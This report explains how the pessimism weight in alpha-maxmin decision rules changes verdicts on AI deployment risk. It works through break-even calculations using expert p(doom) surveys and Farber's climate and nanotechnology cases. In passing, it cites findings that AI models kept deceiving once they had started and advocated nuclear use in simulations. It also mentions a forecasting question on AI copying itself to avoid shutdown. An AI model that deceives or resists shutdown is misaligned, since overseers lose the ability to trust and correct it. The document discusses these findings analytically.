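# Choosing the pessimism weight in alpha-maxmin judgments of AI risk

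## What is the pessimism weight, and why might AI risk need one?

The pessimism weight, written α, is a number from 0 to 1 that a decision maker places on the worst credible estimate of how an action will turn out. The best credible estimate gets the remainder, 1 − α. The weight is part of a decision rule called alpha-maxmin, which suits choices that must be made when the evidence does not support a single probability.

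The release of a powerful AI system may be such a case. Suppose some well-informed analysts put the chance that the system causes a catastrophe at one in a thousand, others put it at one in twenty, and neither group can show the other to be wrong. A regulator with a fixed limit on acceptable risk needs a single estimate to compare with that limit, and can use α to combine the two estimates into one.

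### Known and unknown probabilities

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that measures how likely an event is. A utility is a number that measures how good or bad the person choosing considers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person takes the action with the highest expected utility.

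In the version of the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, an observer can infer the probabilities from the bets a person prefers rather than from statistics, provided those preferences obey certain axioms. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a class of choices in which many reasonable people violate the axioms and, on reflection, do not want to obey them.

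The simplest of these choices involves two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Urn I has an unknown number of red balls, from 0 to 100, and Urn II has exactly 50 of each colour. Drawing the colour bet on wins $100, and drawing the other wins nothing. Ellsberg asked people which colour they would rather bet on in each urn, and typically they had no preference. He then asked which urn they would rather draw from, first for a bet on red and then for a bet on black. Most people chose Urn II both times, a small minority chose Urn I both times, and some were indifferent.

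No single probability fits the majority's answers. Someone who prefers Urn II whether betting on red or black seems to think each color has less than a 50% chance in Urn I. But the two chances must add up to 100%, so they cannot both be below 50%. The minority's answers imply that both chances are above 50%, which is also impossible.

Ellsberg collected these answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", so they are poor evidence of how common each pattern is, but they do show that the pattern can be deliberate. His contemporary Howard Raiffa concluded instead that people need more drill in following the axioms. Anyone who thinks one probability is always the right summary of a person's uncertainty can still agree with him.

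Ellsberg used the term ambiguity for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, which sets Urn I apart. A bet on Urn II is risky but unambiguous. The majority's preference for known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and these probabilities add up to 1. A decision theorist describes Urn I by listing every distribution that fits the facts. There are 101 of them, one for each possible number of red balls. The distributions that a decision maker treats as credible form the set of priors.

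Ellsberg observed that the cautious majority choose as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, even though they do not expect the worst. The pessimism weight measures the size of this adjustment.

### Why the evidence on AI catastrophe gives a range

The chance of an AI catastrophe resembles Urn I more than Urn II. Lohn (2026) separates randomness from ignorance in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Cyber intrusions involve plenty of both, but they happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics. AI catastrophes have no such record, and their likelihood depends on how a future technology will interact with economies, societies and rival states. Lohn concludes that ignorance is the main form of uncertainty about AI catastrophe and will remain so for some time.

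Experiments give only limited help in estimating AI risk. Lohn cites a finding that AI models which had begun to deceive continued to do so 85% of the time, and another that models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. To get from these measured frequencies to a probability of catastrophe, an analyst still has to estimate when a model would start to deceive, how society would respond, and how far leaders would defer to a machine's advice in a real crisis. There is little data on any of these, and competent people make such different estimates that one study Lohn cites found a 250-fold difference between a sceptical and a concerned group.

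A single stated probability can also hide how much evidence the expert has, which a policymaker would want to know. Lohn divides a judgement into three shares that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert who answers "25%" might hold shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, based on what looks like complete evidence. Another expert who gives the same answer might hold 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. This second expert has almost no evidence, and the little there is splits one to three between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

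One response is to average the estimates and treat the result as an ordinary probability. This is defensible, but it needs a weight for every expert or model, and these weights may be as hard to justify as α. Averaging also discards the disagreement among the estimates. For example, averaging evenly over the possible contents of Urn I gives a 50% chance of red, the same as for Urn II, which makes the majority's preference between the urns look like a mistake.

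Alpha-maxmin preserves the disagreement by using a credible range, which runs from the lowest probability of catastrophe that the decision maker takes seriously (p_low) to the highest (p_high). Someone has to decide which estimates are credible before applying the rule, because the evidence alone doesn't determine the range. Lohn proposes reporting both the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and how plausible a catastrophe remains given that evidence, but warns that these two measures are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, especially when experts conflict.

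### The rule and its special cases

For each available action, find the expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set of priors, and again under the most favourable one. Then mix them:

score = α × (worst expected utility) + (1 − α) × (best expected utility)

The decision maker picks the action with the highest score. Economists often call this rule α-MEU, where MEU stands for maxmin expected utility. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, describe it as a widely used model of choice under ambiguity. They assume that the set of priors is closed and convex, which means that the probabilities of a single event, such as a catastrophe, form an unbroken interval that includes its end points.

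When α = 1, only the worst estimate counts, which is the maxmin expected utility rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. When α = 0, only the best counts. If the set of priors contains a single distribution, the worst and best estimates are the same, so α has no effect and the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

The urns show how the weight α affects choices. Suppose winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0. A bet on either colour from Urn II scores 0.5 whatever α is, because the probability of winning is known to be 0.5. A bet on red from Urn I has a worst expected utility of 0 (no red balls) and a best of 1 (all red), so it scores 1 − α, and so does a bet on black. Anyone with α above 0.5 will choose Urn II for both colours, anyone with α below 0.5 will choose Urn I for both, and anyone with α at exactly 0.5 will be indifferent. Varying α therefore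 reproduces all three groups of answers that Ellsberg reported.

The idea predates the urns. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces it to a three-page note from February 1951 by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. He was interested in cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities, so his rule, now called the Hurwicz criterion, averages the utilities of an action's worst and best outcomes. According to *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 2013), Hurwicz also suggested, in a second 1951 paper, extending the rule to partly known probabilities by using expected utilities instead of the utilities of outcomes. This report uses "alpha-maxmin" to mean that extension.

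Pittarelli also gives a reason not to stay at α = 1. In the example, one action has an expected utility between 4.8 and 6, and another has an expected utility between 4.7 and 950. A decision maker who looks only at the worst case must take the first, giving up a possible gain of hundreds of units to raise the worst case by 0.1. Any α below about 0.9999 reverses the choice. The example is extreme and doesn't show which lower value would be right.

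### From utilities to one probability of catastrophe

A release decision allows a simpler form of the rule. Suppose that releasing an AI system ends either well, with utility g, or in catastrophe, with a far lower utility c. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected utility of releasing is g − p × (g − c), which falls steadily as p rises. The worst expected utility therefore comes from p_high and the best from p_low. Putting both into the rule gives a score of

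g − (g − c) × [α·p_high + (1 − α)·p_low]

The expression in square brackets sits exactly where a known probability of catastrophe would sit. It is the weighted estimate:

weighted estimate = α·p_high + (1 − α)·p_low

A reviewer compares this figure with the acceptance limit (T), the highest probability of catastrophe at which a deployment is still acceptable. A regulator may set T directly, or it can be derived from the stakes. If holding the system back has a known utility h and no chance of catastrophe, releasing it scores higher whenever the weighted estimate is below (g − h)/(g − c), so T equals that ratio. For example, if a successful release is 1 unit better than holding back and 100 units better than a catastrophe, T is 1%. Two reviewers can agree on how much risk the benefits are worth, which determines T, but disagree on how to treat uncertainty about the risk, which determines the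 pessimism weight, or the reverse.

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to release a new frontier model, and its reviewers take seriously every estimate from 0.1% to 5% for the probability that the release leads to a catastrophe. The weighted estimate is 5% at α = 1 and 0.1% at α = 0. At α = 0.5 it is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 2.55%, so the release would pass under a limit of 3% but fail under a limit of 1%. For any limit between 0.1% and 5%, the verdict changes at a single value of α, called the break-even α.

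An equal split is neutral with the urns, because the possible chances of red lie evenly around 50%. In the stylised release, however, the high estimate contributes 2.5 of the 2.55 percentage points. Cutting p_low tenfold, to 0.01%, would lower the weighted estimate only to 2.505%, while doubling p_high to 10% would raise it to 5.05%. The result also doesn't depend on how many analysts give each estimate. Fifty estimates of 0.1% and one of 5% give the same result as one estimate of 0.1% and fifty of 5%, as long as the reviewers regard the lone dissenter as credible.

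### Which end the weight sits on

Authors disagree about whether α is the weight on the worst case or the best case, which is easy to miss because the formulas look so alike. Frick and colleagues put α on the worst case, as does Pittarelli, so α = 1 is the most pessimistic setting. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* presents Hurwicz's rule in terms of the weight on the best case. Hope, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *What If We Only Know Hurwicz's Optimism-Pessimism Parameter with Interval Uncertainty?*, likewise reserve α = 1 for "absolute optimists".

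Teaching material often puts α on the best case. The textbook chapter *Decision theory* calls α a "coefficient of realism", with 1 for absolute optimism, but says "coefficient of optimism" would be a better name. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) uses that second name. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) uses both conventions in a single paragraph, where the wording puts α on the worst-case utility and the formula directly below puts it on the best-case utility.

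For the stylised release the difference is large:

| Stated α | Weighted estimate if α is on the worst case | Weighted estimate if α is on the best case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.08% | 4.02% |
| 0.5 | 2.55% | 2.55% |
| 0.8 | 4.02% | 1.08% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |

If the limit is 3%, a reviewer who reports "α = 0.8" has rejected the release under one convention and approved it under the other.

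Formulas can also be misread when they use probabilities of harm instead of utilities, because the worst case is then the maximum of the range rather than the minimum. A formula that puts α on the maximum is therefore optimistic when applied to utilities and pessimistic when applied to probabilities of catastrophe. The safest way to check a published value is to see what the formula gives at α = 1. If only the best case counts, subtracting the value from 1 converts it to the convention used from here on, in which α is the weight on the worst case and a higher α means more pessimism.

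## At what weight does a verdict on an AI deployment change?

A deployment passes when its weighted estimate is no higher than the acceptance limit, so the verdict changes at the α that makes the two equal:

α·p_high + (1 − α)·p_low = T

Collecting the terms in α turns the left-hand side into p_low + α·(p_high − p_low). Subtracting p_low from both sides and dividing by the width of the range then gives

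break-even α = (T − p_low) / (p_high − p_low)

The break-even α is the distance from the low end of the credible range to the limit, divided by the width of the range. For the hypothetical release with a range of 0.1% to 5% and a limit of 1%, it is 0.9/4.9, or about 0.18. A reviewer rejects the release if they put more than about 18% of the weight on the worst credible estimate and approves it if they put less. Raising the limit to 3% raises the break-even α to about 0.59.

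The choice of α affects the verdict only when the limit lies inside the credible range. If the limit is below p_low, the formula gives a negative number and the deployment fails at every α, because even the most optimistic credible estimate is too high. The deployment passes at every α if the limit is at or above p_high, where the formula gives 1 or more. With a limit of either 0.05% or 6%, two reviewers of the hypothetical release would reach the same verdict whatever α each of them chose.

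The break-even weight also depends on which scenarios the analysts thought to include when they set the range. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that nobody has assigned a probability to some AI catastrophes because nobody has imagined them. They propose having one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. If this raised the top estimate for the hypothetical release from 5% to 8%, the break-even would fall from 0.18 to 0.11, even though nobody's attitude to uncertainty had changed. The exercise could also lower the top estimate and raise the break-even, since Carpenter and colleagues expect it to temper excessive pessimism as well as complacency.

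### What published estimates imply

The 250-fold gap that Lohn cites comes from an experiment in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, suggested by staff at the study's funder and others in the effective altruism movement. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

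The median sceptic began at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the gap doesn't show how common either view is, but alpha-maxmin doesn't require that information. The medians understate the spread, since some participants in each group gave more extreme answers.

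The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer figures, from a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. It covers a less extreme event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both figures come from the same group and differ only in the assumed pace of progress, so they form a credible range only for a reviewer who cannot say how fast progress will be. A reviewer convinced that progress will be rapid should use 10%.

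*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists individual estimates that range much more widely, from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development. The table gives the break-even α for each range under four possible limits.

| Credible range | Limit 0.01% | Limit 1% | Limit 5% | Limit 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
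| 0.10% to 25% (Rosenberg and colleagues, start) | fails at every α | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.12% to 20% (Rosenberg and colleagues, end) | fails at every α | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2% to 10% (Forecasting Research Institute, by 2100) | fails at every α | fails at every α | 0.38 | passes at every α |
| 0.01% to 95% (Growiec and Prettner) | passes only at α = 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

In the first row, the limit of 0.01% is a tenth of the sceptics' estimate, so the deployment fails at every α. Under a limit of 1%, a reviewer has to put at least 96% of the weight on the sceptics' figure to approve it. Even under a limit of 10%, which would be very lax for an existential catastrophe, a reviewer who weights the two estimates equally would reject it.

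The break-evens are so low because the high estimate dominates, as it did for the hypothetical release, and here the two ends of the range differ by orders of magnitude. When p_low is hundreds of times smaller than p_high, the break-even is roughly T/p_high. For the first row and a limit of 1%, this gives 1/25, or 0.04, close to the exact value of 0.036. Lowering the high estimate from 25% to 10% would raise the break-even to 0.09.

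Further discussion may not remove the need to choose α. The eight weeks of argument moved the break-even for a 1% limit only from 0.036 to 0.044. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find questions answerable by 2030 that would shift their views. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

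The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The two groups agreed much more about a broader set of harms over a longer period. Asked about the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. A range of 30% to 40% fails all four limits at every α.

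The definition of catastrophe has a similar effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, set a much lower bar for a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of reaching that bar between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. Those estimates would also exceed every limit in the table, but each limit is meaningful only for the event it was written for, and a regulator would presumably accept a higher probability of a $100 billion loss than of extinction.

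### A forecast for the century is not the risk of one release

All the ranges in the table describe what AI as a whole might do by 2100, but a reviewer has to judge a single system. Changing the forecast period alone can reverse the verdict. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the two median expert answers were 0.08% and 1% for 2030, 1% and 5% for 2050, and 2% and 10% for 2100. Under a limit of 1%, the 2030 range passes at every α, the 2050 range passes only at α = 0, and the 2100 range fails at every α.

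There is no established way to divide a century's risk among individual releases. As an illustration, suppose the risk came from 100 independent, equally dangerous releases. A 25% risk for the century would then be about 0.29% per release, and a 0.1% risk would be about 0.001%. Every release would pass a 1% limit at every α, yet if the concerned group were right, approving all 100 would carry a 25% chance of catastrophe. If the limit is divided in the same way, to about 0.01% per release, the break-even α becomes 0.03, close to the 0.04 for the century.

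Real releases would not be equally dangerous. Most might add almost nothing to the risk, and a few might account for nearly all of it. The table therefore shows how the rule behaves when informed people disagree this widely, but it does not give the break-even for any actual model. Calculating that would require a range of estimates for that model's release.

### Linear and geometric weighting

Alpha-maxmin combines the two estimates by adding them in proportion, which is called linear weighting. A geometric average multiplies them instead, using the weights as exponents:

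geometric estimate = p_high^α × p_low^(1 − α)

The two methods agree at α = 0 and α = 1 but can be far apart in between. For the range of 0.1% to 25%, an even split gives 12.55% on the linear scale and 1.58% on the geometric one. Setting the geometric estimate equal to the limit and taking logarithms gives its break-even:

geometric break-even α = log(T/p_low) / log(p_high/p_low)

This also measures how far along the range the limit lies, but in multiples instead of percentage points. Going from 0.1% to 1% is one tenfold step, and going from 0.1% to 25% is about 2.4 tenfold steps, so a limit of 1% lies 1/2.4, or 42%, of the way up.

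| Acceptance limit | Linear break-even α | Geometric break-even α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | fails at every α | fails at every α |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.83 |

Under the 1% limit, a reviewer with α = 0.2 would therefore reject a deployment if they weight linearly and approve it if they weight geometrically. For this range, a geometric α of 0.5 gives the same estimate as a linear α of about 0.06, so a reported α means little unless the reviewer also states which weighting they used.

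Expected utility requires linear weighting, although geometric weighting can feel more natural because people often think about small risks in multiples. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce utility by 100 units. The expected loss is 25 units at a probability of 25% and 0.1 units at 0.1%. Alpha-maxmin averages these two losses, so at α = 0.5 the result is 12.55 units, the same as the expected loss from a known 12.55% risk. The geometric average of the two probabilities is 1.58%, which would imply an expected loss of only 1.58 units. A rise in risk from 1% to 2% adds as much expected loss as a rise from 24% to 25%, but geometric averaging counts the first as a doubling and the second as a small change.

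An estimate of zero at the bottom of the range causes another problem for geometric weighting. Growiec and Prettner describe LeCun's estimate as a confident 0%. If a reviewer accepted that as p_low, the geometric estimate would be zero at every α below 1, whatever the other experts thought. Linear weighting avoids this, but a very high estimate can dominate the result. High estimates can also raise an ordinary average well above the median. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%.

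Logarithmic pooling, a close relative of geometric weighting, does have a published use. In Lohn's description, the analyst raises each expert's assessment to a power, with the powers adding up to 1, and multiplies the results. The analyst then rescales the products so that the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 1. For the range of 0.1% to 25%, equal powers give 1.8%, and the break-even pessimism weight for a 1% limit is about 0.40.

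Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. It suits that purpose partly because a new test result that doubles every expert's odds of catastrophe also doubles the pooled odds. However, the powers measure how much the analyst trusts each expert, not how cautious to be, and pooling produces a single probability for an ordinary expected-utility calculation. A reviewer could defend the method as a way to estimate the risk, but the power on the higher estimate would not be the α of alpha-maxmin.

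### Total risk and added risk

So far the comparison has been between a limit and the total risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if the system is deployed. Holding a system back can also be risky, for instance if it would have strengthened defences against attack or if a less careful rival fills the gap. The added risk is the chance of catastrophe with deployment minus the chance without it. Consider two equally credible models of what would happen:

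| | Risk if deployed | Risk if held back | Added risk of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 5% | −4 points |
| Model B | 5% | 1% | +4 points |

Total risk ranges from 1% to 5% for both deployment and holding back. Each option has a weighted estimate of (1 + 4α)%, so the rule ranks them equally at every α. The added risk from deployment ranges from −4 to +4 percentage points, which gives a weighted estimate of 4α − 4(1 − α), or 8α − 4. This is positive whenever α is above 0.5, so a reviewer who allows no added risk would reject deployment at any such α, even though the facts and the weight are the same in both calculations.

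The results differ because the two calculations combine the models differently. At α = 1, the total-risk calculation uses model B for deployment and model A for holding back, although the two models cannot both be true. The added-risk calculation applies one model at a time to both actions, which seems more sensible, but it treats holding back as the baseline. If the reviewer instead calculates the added risk of holding back, the weighted figure is again 8α − 4, so a reviewer who uses added risk with an α above 0.5 will reject whichever action they describe as the change.

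Standard alpha-maxmin scores each action separately, which corresponds to total risk. But a fixed limit on total risk can still rule out every action. With a limit of 3%, both actions in the example have a break-even of 0.5, so a reviewer with α = 0.6 would find both unacceptable and still have to choose one. The two framings agree if every credible model gives the same risk for holding back. If that risk were 2%, the reviewer could subtract 2 points from both the range and the limit without changing the break-even.

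Proposed limits for AI often refer to added risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a rule needs estimates of what would happen without the system, which published forecasts rarely provide. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey comes close. Its median expert estimate of risk by 2100 is 8 percentage points higher in the rapid-progress scenario than in the slow one. But that difference covers the whole field, so it cannot be assigned to one company's release, and it compares rapid progress with slow progress instead of with no progress.

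### Where numerical limits come from

Safety regulation in other industries is one source of risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

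These numbers don't transfer directly to AI, because the nuclear figures concern the death of an individual and both industries state their limits per unit of operation, for which a released AI model has no obvious equivalent. They are still some guide to how strict a regulator might be. One in 10,000, or 0.01%, is the tightest limit in the tables above, and a regulator would presumably set a limit at least as strict for a catastrophe that kills millions of people as for a single death. If a regulator applied a limit of 0.01% or less to a system whose lowest credible estimate was 0.1%, it would reject the system whatever the value of α.

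AI companies have been slower to state such numbers. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, but they may define a threshold by what a model can do instead of by a probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues favour using probability limits mainly to help choose these capability thresholds. They regard estimates of AI risk as too unreliable to decide a case on their own, and they warn that a strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. This unreliability is also a reason not to decide a case only by comparing a weighted estimate with a limit, since weighting two unreliable estimates does not make either more reliable.

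Whoever sets a risk limit has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safety measures should count, and account for uncertainty about the harms and benefits. Accounting for uncertainty in the limit can lead to double counting. Suppose a regulator would accept a 5% risk if the probability were well established, but lowers the limit to 1% because the estimates are so poor. For the range of 0.1% to 25%, this reduces the break-even α from 0.20 to 0.04. If the reviewer then chooses a high α for the same reason, the same uncertainty counts against the deployment twice. To avoid this, the regulator can set the limit as if the probability were known and account for the uncertainty only through α.

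Economic models offer a way to derive a limit from the stakes. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner choosing between two futures. In one, humans keep control, there is no extinction risk from AI, and the economy grows at 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over decision-making, and either humanity dies out immediately, with probability p, or the economy grows much faster. If W₀ is the total welfare of the safe future and W_A that of the fast-growing one, the planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W_A = W₀. The highest tolerable risk is therefore

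T = 1 − W₀/W_A

This is the earlier formula for a limit based on the stakes, (g − h)/(g − c), with the utility of extinction set to zero. Welfare falls linearly as p rises, so the linear version of α fits this model too.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, and a higher coefficient means that the value falls faster. With growth of 30% a year after an AI takeover and a discount rate of 3% a year on future welfare, Growiec and Prettner's tables give tolerable risks of about 45% for a coefficient of 1, 0.28% for 1.5, and 0.001% for 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, which is a slip: the table shows 0.0028 as a proportion.)

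When the coefficient is above 1, welfare has a ceiling however high consumption rises. The safe future provides only about 55% of the welfare of the fast-growing one at a coefficient of 1, but about 99.7% at 1.5, which leaves the planner little reason to gamble. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which match most estimates from individual behaviour, but they advise caution because nobody knows whether the same coefficient describes humanity's attitude to extinction. Their planner also makes a single choice about AI for the whole world, so the results don't set limits for individual releases.

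Even so, the limit can matter more than α in this model. For the range of 0.1% to 25%, the deployment passes at every α if the limit is 45% and fails at every α if the limit is 0.001%. With a limit of 0.28%, the break-even α is about 0.007. Two reviewers with the same range and pessimism weight, but coefficients of 1 and 2, would reach opposite verdicts, and changing α would not make them agree.

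## What happened when the weight was applied to climate change and nanotechnology?

In 2011 the legal scholar Daniel Farber proposed alpha-maxmin as a rule for regulators and applied it to climate change and nanotechnology. Regulators had no agreed probabilities in either case for the outcomes that worried them most. On Farber's figures for climate change, almost any α gives the same answer, but the answer for nanotechnology depends on which α is chosen.

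In *Uncertainty*, an excerpt from the original article, Farber (2012) called the rule the α-precautionary principle and placed it between two existing approaches. American agencies mostly use quantitative risk assessment, which can lead them to ignore dangers they cannot quantify. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. The European Union favours the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty does not justify inaction. Farber considered the principle sound advice but not a method of analysis, and critics object that it is vague and overlooks the risks that regulation creates.

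Farber's version counts lost benefits as well as harms. A regulator answers three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how optimistic or pessimistic should the regulator be in balancing them? Farber argued that politicians and the public can understand all three questions, so officials make the value judgements instead of leaving them hidden in technical analysis. He also suggested that a central office could set benchmark values of α.

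Farber also used α to deal with systems that have fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than a bell curve implies. Data on the extremes are too scarce to show how fat the tail is, so he suggested cutting the range off at some plausible worst case and giving that case a heavy weight to make up for the even worse outcomes left out. A high α might then reflect where the analyst cut the range rather than how pessimistic the regulator is.

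Farber (2022) brought AI into the argument in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a working paper for what is now the Institute for Law and AI. The paper lists "runaway AI" among catastrophes whose likelihood is hard to quantify because nothing like them has happened before. It repeats the three questions but doesn't work through an AI case or suggest a value of α. It defends ambiguity aversion on the grounds that when two models of a situation have completely different implications, people probably don't understand the situation, and the truth may lie outside both models, as if Ellsberg's Urn I might also contain green balls.

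### Climate change

Farber applied the rule to the cost of doing nothing about climate change, counting any benefit as a negative harm. He began with α = 0.5, a worst case of $1 trillion and a best case of no harm, which gives a cost of $500 billion. He then considered a much worse catastrophe. The economist Martin Weitzman had estimated a 5% chance of warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, which could end civilisation. Farber valued that loss at $1,000 trillion. To favour inaction in every other respect, he assumed that warming would bring a $1 trillion benefit in the best case and set α at only 0.01. In trillions of dollars, the cost of doing nothing is still

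0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1 ≈ 9

The loss and the gain cancel when 1,000α = 1 − α, so the break-even α is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. With any more weight than that on the worst case, doing nothing has a net cost. Prevention also costs money, which raises the break-even. If a policy costing $9 trillion removed the whole risk, a regulator would need an α of about 0.01 to choose it. Farber thought a more precise answer would make no practical difference, because the rule already justified more precaution than any political system was likely to deliver.

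Farber's calculation understates the potential loss tenfold. He took the figure from the economist William Nordhaus, who put the discounted value of world consumption at around $10^16, but Farber converted this to $1,000 trillion instead of $10,000 trillion. The correct figure raises the cost of doing nothing at α = 0.01 to about $99 trillion and lowers the break-even α to about 0.0001, which strengthens his conclusion. The Regulatory Review's August 2012 summary, *The "α-Precautionary Principle"*, repeats the uncorrected $9 trillion.

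A bigger problem is that Farber put the weight on the collapse of civilisation itself, as if the worst case were certain to happen. That is the original Hurwicz criterion rather than alpha-maxmin, which would use the expected harm under the worst credible distribution. Suppose that distribution gives a 1% chance of losing $1,000 trillion and a 99% chance of gaining $1 trillion. Its expected harm is already only about $9 trillion before any pessimism weight is applied. With a weight of 0.01 on this distribution and 0.99 on the best case, doing nothing has a net benefit of about $0.9 trillion instead of a cost.

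On this reading, the break-even weight is about 0.1 with Farber's figure for the loss and 0.01 with the corrected one. A moderately cautious regulator would still act, but it is no longer true that almost every regulator would. But Weitzman's 1% was a best guess, and a higher worst credible probability would lower the break-even weight again.

In *Climate Policy and Uncertainty*, the economist Alexander Golub (2012) took Farber's α of 0.01 to reflect the probability of catastrophic warming of up to 20°C, although Farber had presented it as a measure of optimism. Golub's reading fits the arithmetic, and it would make the $9 trillion an ordinary expected loss, with no pessimism weight in the calculation. Golub also thought that α should be lower for stricter emissions targets. That makes sense for a probability, since lower emissions make catastrophe less likely, but there is no obvious reason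 for a regulator's attitude to uncertainty to change with the target.

The same mixture appears in the Stern Review, the economist Nicholas Stern's study of climate change for the British government. Farber reports that the review used similar reasoning to suggest that the cost of climate change was between 13% and 20% of current global consumption. Stern based the weight partly on "crude judgments about likelihoods" of different probability distributions, and partly on the severity of the losses and the policymaker's basic cautiousness. α is meant to measure only cautiousness. The utilities already account for severity, and a judgement about likelihoods is a reason to revise the set of priors or to move towards a single probability.

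### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology uses materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, where substances can behave differently than they do in bulk. Farber listed possible benefits such as new cancer treatments, better renewable energy and universal access to clean water. But researchers had found that some nanomaterials could damage the lungs of mice and the brains of fish, and few had studied the effects on people. Farber saw little prospect of assigning probabilities to any of these outcomes.

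Because nanotechnology could bring a large gain as well as a large loss, Farber concluded that the principle would probably not justify blocking research and development, though it would justify some caution. The article gives no α or dollar figures for this case, so readers cannot check the conclusion or see how much it depends on Farber's own optimism.

In the slides for his talk *Dealing with Catastrophic Harms and Uncertainty*, Farber gives nanotechnology a worst case of a $1 trillion loss, a best case of a $1 trillion gain, and equal weights, so the result is zero. Raising the weight on the worst case from 0.5 to 0.6 produces a weighted loss of $200 billion, and lowering it to 0.4 produces a gain of the same size. The slides are also inconsistent about which case α applies to. Their formula puts the weight on the best case, but their climate example combines a weight of 0.1 with a worst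 case of $1 trillion a year to get $100 billion, which is correct only if the weight is on the worst case. The inconsistency doesn't affect the nanotechnology result because the weights there are equal.

In the article, Farber recommended a policy between a ban and unrestricted use, with sustained safety research and limits on uses that might expose the public until more was known. A hypothetical extension of his numbers shows why such a policy can appeal to people with very different values of α. If restrictions reduced the possible loss from $1 trillion to $0.2 trillion and the possible gain from $1 trillion to $0.8 trillion, restricted use would score best for any α between 0.2 and 0.8. Stronger optimists would prefer no restrictions, and stronger pessimists would prefer a ban.

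### Two published replies

Golub preferred real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to change course later. A regulator who sets an emissions target will have to correct it as evidence arrives, and Golub wanted to count the expected cost of those corrections from the start. On the damage side, this cost is the average amount by which damage exceeds the level the regulator planned for, counting any outcome below that level as zero. For example, if there is a 90% chance of 1 unit of damage and a 10% chance of 11 units, the expected damage is 2 units. A regulator who plans for 2 units faces an expected correction cost of 0.1 × (11 − 2), or 0.9 units.

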